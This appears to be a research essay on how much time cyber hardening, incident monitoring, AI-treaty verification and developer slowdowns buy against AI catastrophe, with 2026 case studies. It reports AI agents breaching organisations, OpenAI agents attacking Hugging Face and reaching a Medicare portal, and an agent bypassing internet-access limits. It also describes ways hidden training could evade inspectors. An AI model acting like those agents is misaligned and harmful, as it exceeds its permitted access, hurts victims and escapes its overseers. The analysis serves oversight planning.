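GLM-5.3 is a weak test of Lambert's claim. On Epoch's index, it is at about the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, so its release doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly. It also arrived after defenders had spent months patching, which may be one reason little happened. The people Lambert criticises are not certain either. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had warned of an "actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos, is 50/50 on whether the claims about it were overstated (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

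### Doing without the best model

The PaperCut campaign shows how little capability an attacker needs once someone else has revealed a flaw. PaperCut warned customers on 27 August and shipped patches the next day (Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*, 2026). Someone was therefore exploiting the flaws before the patch existed. The attacker that GreyNoise followed started preparing four days after the warning and broke into the first victim less than four hours later (Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*).

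AI agents exploited flaws in PaperCut to compromise at least 440 installations in 395 organisations across 48 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026). At one point they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Over half of the victims were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to who buys PaperCut rather than to deliberate targeting. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into organisations in several of them.

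The attacker began four days after the warning and made the first break-in after about four hours of work. Faster models could save only some of those four hours. A system that watched for new patches and started by itself could also save the four days, and attackers have begun to build such systems. The server that Google described in November held one configured to compare code before and after a patch, prepare exploits and carry out steps of an attack without human approval. Investigators found stolen data on the server, but Google did not show that every exploit worked or that every intrusion was fully automated.

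The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 of the 395 organisations. Ordinary defences probably stopped them at some of the others, and a firewall defeated at least one attempt. But GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker wanted full control or meant to pass the access on to others, so defences didn't necessarily stop the agents at all of the other 383.

Open-weight models may already be good enough for attackers who build exploits from published patches. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 Firefox security patches, the model built eight working exploits. On 21 patches for the core of Windows, the slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Less than five months later, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits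 before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

The head start on this task had ended by October, but Hacktron's harder test still showed a gap between open and closed models that month. An estimate therefore needs a separate date for each task that matters to the named catastrophe.

Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, who found that his own AI agents could rediscover a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. He writes that he could have been exploiting it well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison comments that this seems incompatible with how open-source projects keep flaws secret while they prepare a fix. The exposure window may therefore need to start when the first hint gets out, rather than when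 the patch is released.

The models that let attackers catch up also help defenders left out of the early-access programmes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. An open-weight release that ends the head start of 200 selected organisations may also be the first good tool a small project gets, so the hazard may rise less than it would if only attackers gained.

### Why blocking one route buys less than expected

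Records of past attacks show which routes attackers preferred, but not which others they could have used. Suppose 60% of past break-ins came through unpatched servers, and defenders close that route completely. If everyone who used it gives up, the hazard falls by 60%. If 80% of them instead switch to another route, such as stolen passwords, and succeed three quarters as often, they recover 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 36 percentage points, so the hazard falls by only 24%. If the hazard doubles every four months, the most time defenders could gain drops from 5.3 months to 1.6.

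Attackers who will accept any victim have plenty of unprotected ones to switch to. When PaperCut released its emergency patches, 47% of the installations tracked by the security company Huntress ran versions too old to receive one. When PHP2Shell was disclosed, 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported. An attacker with one particular target can't switch to another victim, but may care enough to try every remaining way in.

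Attackers take time to switch, so a defence may work well at first and then erode. In the earlier illustration, cutting the hazard to a tenth bought 9.6 months. Suppose attackers also find ways round the defence, and that this alone would double the remaining hazard every eight months, on top of the usual doubling every four. With the defence in place, the hazard then doubles about every 2.7 months, and the time bought falls to 6.6 months. Nobody has measured how fast defences erode, and an evaluator who tests a defence only in its first weeks would miss the erosion.

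### Defences that are harder to get around

A patch for one flaw often leaves similar flaws unfixed, so an attacker may need only a short search to find another. Two days after the PHP2Shell fixes, PHP published an advisory for a related flaw that affected fully patched versions. Researchers at watchTowr, a security company, found several ways around PaperCut's first patches.

Removing a whole class of flaws forces attackers to change their methods more than fixing individual flaws does. Both PHP2Shell flaws were memory errors, which let an attacker read or corrupt data that a program should protect. Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors, including those that nobody has found yet. Anthropic lists rebuilding old code in these languages among the defensive uses of Mythos-class models. The work is slow, and the new code can contain other mistakes. PaperCut's server already runs on Java,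 which is memory-safe, but attackers got in through flaws in its access control and in how it loaded code.

Exposing fewer systems protects against many kinds of flaw at once. On 27 August, PaperCut told customers to let only trusted addresses reach its web interface. Customers could do this a day before the first patch and four days before the attacker described by GreyNoise began preparing, even if their version was too old to patch. An attacker would then have to get inside the network or take over a trusted address before using any flaw in the interface, known or unknown.

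The same measure can protect equipment that few software-hardening campaigns reach. In October, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, and a second wave hit more than 100 sites in other European countries in November. There is no public evidence that they used AI, and investigators have not confirmed how they got in. France's incident response agency advised operators to take the controllers' management pages off the public internet and restore remote access through protected networks. This lets contractors keep monitoring the equipment, but a stolen contractor password would still let an attacker in.

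## How much warning monitoring and verification give

Monitoring gains time only if someone can act on the warning before the harm happens, so an estimate has to include how long people take to respond. Responding often takes longer than raising the alarm, and AI may do less to speed it up.

### Detection plus response

Winn Schwartau, a security writer, turned this idea into a rule for computer networks in 1999. Let *P* be how long the protection holds an attacker up, *D* the time needed to detect the attack, and *R* the time needed to respond. The defence works if

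*P* > *D* + *R*.

His example is a robbery at a jewellery shop. The alarm takes a second to go off, and the robbers expect the police two minutes later. If the window doesn't slow them down at all, they have 121 seconds in the shop. If the alarm goes off at the first blow and the glass takes three minutes to break, the police arrive before the robbers get in. An article in Times Higher Education applies the same arithmetic to networks and measures risk by how long an intruder can do damage undisturbed. It recommends working on detection and response because nobody can measure how long the protection will hold.

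Faster detection does not stop an attack if the response is too slow. Suppose an intruder in a power company's network needs 14 days to reach the controls that could cause a blackout. The company takes 10 days to notice the intruder and another 21 to shut it out, because it has to wait for replacement equipment. The intruder reaches the controls 17 days before the company can shut it out. With an AI monitoring system that detects intruders within minutes, the company would still be a week too late. If it instead kept its old detection system and stored spare equipment on site, cutting the response to three days, it would shut the intruder out on day 13.

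The new monitoring system would still have helped against harm that builds up daily, such as data theft, by cutting the intruder's undisturbed time from 17 days to seven. It would not have helped against a blackout that a single command can trigger.

### The chance of missing it

Inspections can also miss violations. If each inspection has an independent chance *p* of finding a violation, detection takes an average of 1/*p* inspection periods.

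The average detection time can be misleading when there is a deadline. Suppose a secret AI training project needs 12 months. Inspectors visit every month with a 25% chance of finding it, and governments need three months after that to stop it. On average, inspectors find the project after four months and governments stop it after seven, well within the deadline. But only the first nine inspections come early enough, and the chance that all nine miss the project is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5%. If governments need nine months to respond, only the first three inspections come early enough, and the project succeeds 42% of the time.

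Suppose such projects account for the whole hazard, and the hazard doubles every four months. Under the earlier bound on time bought, stopping 92.5% of the projects buys at most about 15 months, while stopping 58% buys at most five. The slower response therefore gives up to ten months less safe time, even though the inspections are equally good.

Inspections are unlikely to be independent in practice. An inspector who overlooked a hidden room last month will probably overlook it again. Suppose half of all secret projects have a 50% chance of discovery at each visit, and the other half are in places nobody visits. The first round of inspections finds 25% of all the projects, but inspectors never find the other half.

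### Two incidents from 2026

In two real incidents, warnings came days or weeks after the event. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The second incident involved access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September.

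A warning can be late for three reasons. The *detection delay* is the time until somebody notices that something is wrong. The *attribution delay* is the further time until somebody knows who or what caused it. The *notification delay* is the time it takes to tell the people who need to act.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start, so detection took at most that long. Attribution took until the ninth day. Hugging Face could remove the intruder from its own systems without knowing where it came from, but OpenAI could not deliberately shut down the agents responsible until it knew they were its own. For that shutdown, *D* + *R* was at least nine days, while the attack took no more than three. Even an instant shutdown on 20 July would have come a week after the attack ended, though it could still have protected other targets.

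The Medicare warning was much slower, coming 84 days after the access. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on which day in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. In the earlier illustration of a growing hazard, the whole risk budget lasted about 3.7 months, so an 84-day delay would use up about three quarters of that time. The training pauses that followed the incidents could prevent later ones but could not recover the time already lost.

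If OpenAI had checked for such incidents once a week, and the wait for detection was typical, *p* would be between about 9% and 16% a week, but one case is far too little to rely on. The known cases also make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered.

### Breakout time

Arms control involves the same race, usually over months instead of days. *Breakout time* is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability after abandoning an agreement, so it takes the place of *P* in Schwartau's rule.

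The best-known example is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Before it, the US government estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The agreement lengthened this to about a year by limiting the centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. Iran could still have broken the agreement, but other governments would have had longer to notice and respond. The estimate covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and building a working bomb from it would have taken longer.

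The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sets its *timeliness goals* according to how soon someone could turn a material into a weapon. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, or within three months if the material is in spent fuel. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing, the goal is a year. These goals cover only detection, so a government that learns after a month that plutonium is missing may have little or no time left to respond.

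*AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes the same approach for a pause in AI development. The highest permitted capability would be far enough below the dangerous level that anyone cheating would need two to three years to reach it. The essay proposes a longer margin than Iran's one year because AI progress is harder to predict. If the true time is a third of the estimate, a three-year estimate still leaves governments a year, which is enough time to react, while a one-year estimate leaves four months, which may not be enough.

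A treaty could lengthen breakout time by permitting weaker models, fewer chips or both. In the essay's example, a stronger model with a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as a weaker one with twice as many. But according to the essay, AI that can fully automate its own improvement is only one to two years away at current rates. Freezing progress could therefore fall short of the target, and the essay suggests also destroying the weights (the learned parameters) of the strongest existing models. This would set developers back no further than the best open-weight models. It would also be hard to verify, because weights are files and a government can't easily prove that no copies remain.

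### What inspectors would have to find

An agreement limiting AI training requires each side to know where the other's chips are and what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models are not far above the 10²⁴ limit. For example, training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

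The proposal also bans any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half its capacity, someone cheating with one hidden cluster of this size would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴-operation limit.

Monitored sites would allow a much faster response. In the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve a run, and the coalition's technical body could pause it if the results were alarming. *R* could be close to zero for a declared run, but undeclared runs would be hard to find.

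*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to look for hidden data centres:

- Suppliers' records can show who bought the specialised components that a data centre needs besides its chips.
- Inspectors can compare a building with its plans, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites, to check for hidden rooms.
- Satellite and infrared images can point to sites that inspectors should visit.

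These methods work best against large sites. A developer could instead spread training over many small ones, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that this will become easier. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips. Slowing the connections between chips could block large training runs while still allowing the chips to run existing models, but it has many drawbacks. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still be useful if training were spread out.

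MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret. This is MIRI's forecast for a system that it proposes and that does not exist.

The record of chip smuggling is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. At about $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy roughly 32,000 chips, enough for 2,000 clusters at the proposed 16-chip limit, though smuggled chips probably cost more. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It published its findings in September 2026, at least eight months after the shipments and probably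 years after some of them. Governments may have known earlier, and they were not running the inspection system that an agreement would create. But inspectors under an agreement would still have to find the chips smuggled in these years.

### How long a hidden project could run

The AI Futures Project has published a more optimistic estimate in support of Plan A, its proposal for a US–China agreement. Under the plan, the two countries would locate existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports that the countries could locate 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

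The 1.5% is close to the top of the project's range. As quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement. The median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the diversion.

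That is a small share of a very large total, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. In theory, 1.5 million H100s at half capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes, although chips scattered over many hiding places couldn't all work on one run. So the hidden project would have plenty of computing power for runs that the MIRI proposal bans. The estimate of more than a decade depends on a dangerous system needing far more computing power than that, and on few new algorithms leaking to the secret project. The AI Futures Project's staff had different intuitions about covert projects and say that substantial uncertainty remains.

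Better algorithms shorten breakout time because they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower a limit of 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to keep the same control. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the number of operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

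A hidden project could exploit this trend by waiting. Suppose its chips would need eight years to train a dangerous model with today's algorithms, and the project gets each year's improvements. Its best plan is to wait about two years and then train for 11 months, finishing the model in under three years. During the wait, the chips could be switched off, so they would produce no heat for satellites to detect.

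This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Plan A also limits algorithmic progress, but it lets the declared stock of chips grow, on the grounds that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to hidden projects. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because each country could quickly use them for the forbidden research if the agreement broke down.

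Inspections would not prevent a country from openly leaving an agreement and using all its declared data centres for a breakout. The detection delay would be zero, so the outcome would depend on how fast other countries could respond.

### A breakout time that shrinks

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a country six months behind the leader that would need 12 months to catch up when the leader stops. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the later the country secretly resumes training, the faster it catches up. It would need 6.89 months if it resumed at month 18.9 and 5.74 months if it resumed at month 24. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

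Suppose inspectors need three months to detect a secret project and governments need six more to respond. That nine-month total is short enough at the start of the pause but too long by month 18.9. By month 24, only 5.74 months are available, so inspectors and governments would have to work about 1.6 times as fast.

Governments also have to be willing to pay for monitoring, and they need more of it as the time to respond shrinks. In the scenario, both countries have enough reason to cooperate until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they have enough reason until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, they don't have enough even at the start. These results depend on assumed national interests and costs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

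An estimator should not assume that the agreement delays a dangerous capability by its full duration. Suppose a country would reach the capability in 12 months without an agreement. It complies with a pause for two years and then leaves, but by then it has enough extra chips to finish the remaining work in six months. The capability arrives after 30 months instead of 12, so the two-year pause delayed it by 18 months.

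### Whether chips can take the place of uranium

An important objection is that AI has no material bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Algorithms and model weights can spread as files, which inspectors can't physically measure.

Advocates of verification usually point out that training still needs chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify because advanced AI depends on it. *AI Breakout Time* adds that some parts of the chip supply chain are easier to control than the nuclear supply chain. A country can usually buy centrifuge parts from a Western, Chinese or Russian supplier, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML produces about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each.

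This reply is convincing for future chips but much less so for existing ones. Iran had no bomb when it signed its agreement, while AI developers already have large stocks of chips that they can reuse. Scher and colleagues concede that these existing chips could make breakout time too short. They write that destroying the chips and closing the supply chain might lengthen it to a decade or more, but they chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

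The essay also argues that AI differs because each advance speeds up the next, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help a country enrich the other half. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a country with a stock of reactor fuel has already done more than half the work of enriching that uranium for a bomb. This is one reason the Iran agreement limited low-enriched uranium, and it supports stopping AI development well below the dangerous level. But nobody can calculate how much work remains before AI reaches that level, as physicists can for enriching uranium. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, so controls on training would come too late.

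### How long the system would take to build

Verification gives no warning until it is working. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the more effective methods would take two years or more to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that verification of data centres will be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes requires new hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse sensitive data without revealing it.

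In the earlier example, the oversight clock had ten months left. A system that took two years to build would arrive 14 months too late, unless something else delayed the dangerous model. A long construction period would also give countries time to cheat. The AI Futures Project's range assumes a year of secret diversion before the agreement, and a country that expected inspections could do the same while the system was being built.

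Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Developers also need to test the equipment against people who try to defeat it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one such trial by the start-up Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

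Governments could start with simpler methods. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. This is more intrusive but avoids waiting for new hardware. The think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them early could shorten the delay if the two governments later agreed to a pause.

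### When there are too many alarms

False alarms delay the response because people have to investigate them. Suppose an inspection agency monitors 2,000 sites, one of which hides a project, and can investigate 50 a year. Its detector has a 90% chance of flagging that site but also flags 5% of the others, or about 100. Inspectors can investigate only about half the flagged sites that year, so they have about a 45% chance of investigating the one with the project.

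The agency could make the detector less sensitive, so that it has a 70% chance of flagging the guilty site but flags only 2% of the innocent ones. That gives about 40 false alarms, few enough for the inspectors to check every flagged site. The chance of investigating the project rises to 70%, although the detector is more likely to miss it. A cheat could reverse this gain by making innocent sites look suspicious.

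False alarms are also harmful between governments, since a wrong accusation could end the agreement it was meant to protect. A government may therefore wait for better evidence before it acts. The AI Futures Project's estimate of hidden chips assumes that the United States lacks *unambiguous* evidence, so American officials might have strong suspicions for months without responding. That delay counts toward *R*, and an agreement could shorten it by specifying what evidence entitles a country to an inspection and how soon the other country must admit inspectors.

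## Whether competitors use up the time

A defence can lose the time it gains if AI developers respond by moving faster. The argument has three premises:

1. Defensive deployment lowers the immediate danger.
2. Developers were holding back partly because of that danger, so they now speed up.
3. Their speed shortens the oversight clock and the rival clock.

In the earlier example, the attack clock had 6 months left and the oversight clock had 10, so delaying attacks by a year added about four months of safety from any AI catastrophe. If developers then work 25% faster, the dangerous model arrives in month 8 and the gain falls to two months. If they work 67% faster, there is no gain. The hardening added no safe time against loss of control to a frontier system, so a 25% speed-up leaves the world with two months less before that risk arrives.

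The first premise is most plausible for cyberattacks. But developers react to the danger they perceive, which may fall during a head start even if hardening has achieved little.

The second premise fails if developers are already moving as fast as their chips, money and staff allow. But in 2026, some developers held back because of danger. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model, partly to protect the model's weights from theft. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic was also keeping some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. Better defences would end both delays sooner, so an estimator shouldn't assume a planned delay will keep its full length when defences improve.

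The third premise depends on whether a model's release or its internal use speeds up. Releasing a finished model earlier doesn't directly bring the next one forward, though it earns money for training and gives rivals outputs to learn from. Using the model inside the company for AI research has a more direct effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement.

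### Do protected people take more risks?

Economists and psychologists call the second premise *risk compensation*, and much of the evidence for it comes from road safety. Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that American car safety rules had not lowered the overall death rate, because less careful driving offset the better protection. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) studied a Munich taxi company that fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. Those taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers took bends more sharply.

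Later studies are less favourable to the idea. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, and found no significant sign that they made people drive carelessly. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the claim that cyclists take more risks when they wear a helmet and only two clearly supported it.

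*Risky business* (Hedlund, 2000) offers a way to reconcile such results. People compensate when they notice the protection, when it affects them, when they have something to gain from taking more risk, and when nobody controls their behaviour tightly. AI developers know about the defences, have a great deal to gain from speed and face few controls, but it is doubtful whether the protection affects them. Patching a hospital's software protects the hospital, and the developer benefits only to the extent that an attack would have brought it lawsuits, regulation or a bad reputation.

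The Munich drivers had fewer accidents after the company made them pay part of the repair costs. This suggests liability could limit risk compensation among AI developers too. But drivers get frequent feedback from small accidents, while a developer may get none before a catastrophe, so we can't use road data to estimate the size of the effect for developers.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

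A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Safety can change a score by at most 1, so cutting corners rarely decides who wins when *μ* is large.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, it was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

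*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the result depends on the gap *Δ* between the top two. To overtake the leader, the second team must set its safety more than *Δ* below the leader's *s*. Winning that way is worth less than *s* − *Δ* to the second team, while losing is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). It gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can set its safety that high and still win. Halving the enmity *e* raises this limit as much as doubling the gap does. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a gap of 0.25 gives a 25% chance of success and a gap of 0.5 gives 50%.

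In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams cut more corners. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Capability range *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

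Knowledge raises the risk in every row, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. The other patterns have exceptions. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is then 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five is unlikely to be weak enough to gamble.

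Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include defensive deployment, but it is easy to add. Suppose a defence prevents half of the disasters that cutting corners would otherwise cause, and no team knows its own or others' capabilities. If the five teams in the table kept their safety at 0.4, the risk would fall from 60% to 30%. But cutting corners is now less dangerous, so in the new equilibrium they drop all precautions and the risk is 50%. For the two teams in the first row, the defence raises the risk from zero to 50%. A defence that prevented 90% of disasters would hold the risk at 10% even if every team dropped all precautions, so a strong defence can remain useful where risk compensation would undo much of the benefit of a weak one.

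This extension covers only defences that work against the winning team's own AI. Patching the world's firewalls may do little against such a system, but it could still affect developers' behaviour in the same way if they believed it worked. The model also assumes a single contest in which the first AI settles everything, and nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies. It supports claims about the direction of each effect, but not about its size in months.

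### What a lead is worth

The simplest way to count the months gained starts with the developer's lead. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its rival and pauses alone for six months. The rival catches up after four months and leads for the last two, so the frontier stands still for only four months.

Slowing down gradually also delays the dangerous model by four months. At half speed, the leader stays ahead for eight months but makes only four months of progress. Both results assume that the rival keeps its usual speed. The rival may slow down without a leader to copy, as in Gan's estimate that closing a lead of four to eight months would take about a year. It may also steal the leader's model and catch up at once.

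The forum post *Slowing AI* points out that a developer that uses up its lead now won't have it later, when a more dangerous model may be close. Some rules would also use up the lead. For example, a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would stop the leaders while smaller developers caught up. Making computing power more expensive would instead slow everyone about equally, and limiting the spread of ideas would mainly slow developers who are behind.

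A developer that stays paused after its lead runs out has, in Carlsmith's terms, dropped out of the race. It can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results, but the companies still racing pose the same danger as before.

In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. But he describes much shorter leads in his second essay, where he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). One company that stopped alone could therefore gain a few months. If all the American companies stopped together, they would have 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up at their usual speed,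 which is 12 to 18 months short of two extra years.

Two parts of Amodei's plan could keep competitors from using up the time. Its last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He also wants to keep China behind by limiting chips and chipmaking equipment and by protecting against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

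In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that America's effective lead is larger than Amodei thinks and leaves more room for caution.

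### How defence could slow the race

Some defensive work protects a developer's lead over competitors. If a thief copies the developer's model weights, the developer loses the months of lead time it could have spent on safety. Anthropic has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

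Whether a delay for security is worthwhile depends on how much it shortens the developer's lead. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over China, and a six-week delay shortens that lead by the full six weeks. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the risk of theft by about 23 percentage points. But Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying pretraining by six weeks, while other research continues, sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. In that case, a reduction of less than 2 percentage points would be enough.

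Verified restraint could let rivals slow down together, so that none has to use up its lead. Carlsmith's earlier example of two countries is a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. Expectations matter more here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. A government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too, and its racing gives the rival the same reason.

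Under the race model, inspectors who reveal how capable each side is could make both cut more corners, as in the table's first row, where the risk rises from 33% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race continues, so this wouldn't apply to an agreement that binds both sides. This is still a reason to prefer inspectors who report whether a developer is keeping its commitments without disclosing how good its models are.

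A frightening incident can also persuade competitors to slow down. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September.

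If hardening had stopped the attack, it might also have prevented the shock that changed people's minds. Monitoring that reveals small incidents early avoids this problem.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

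### Announced and observed slowing in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Both leading companies nevertheless held something back later in the year. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training again after an agent bypassed its limits on internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

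| Developer and period | What it held back | What came out or continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Selected defenders used the model from April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it that month |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of one kind of training, and its largest planned run until 28 August | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
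| OpenAI, from late September | Training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and smaller-scale research continued |

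One company's pause did not stop its rivals from releasing models. The rivals had probably begun training those models months earlier, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause.

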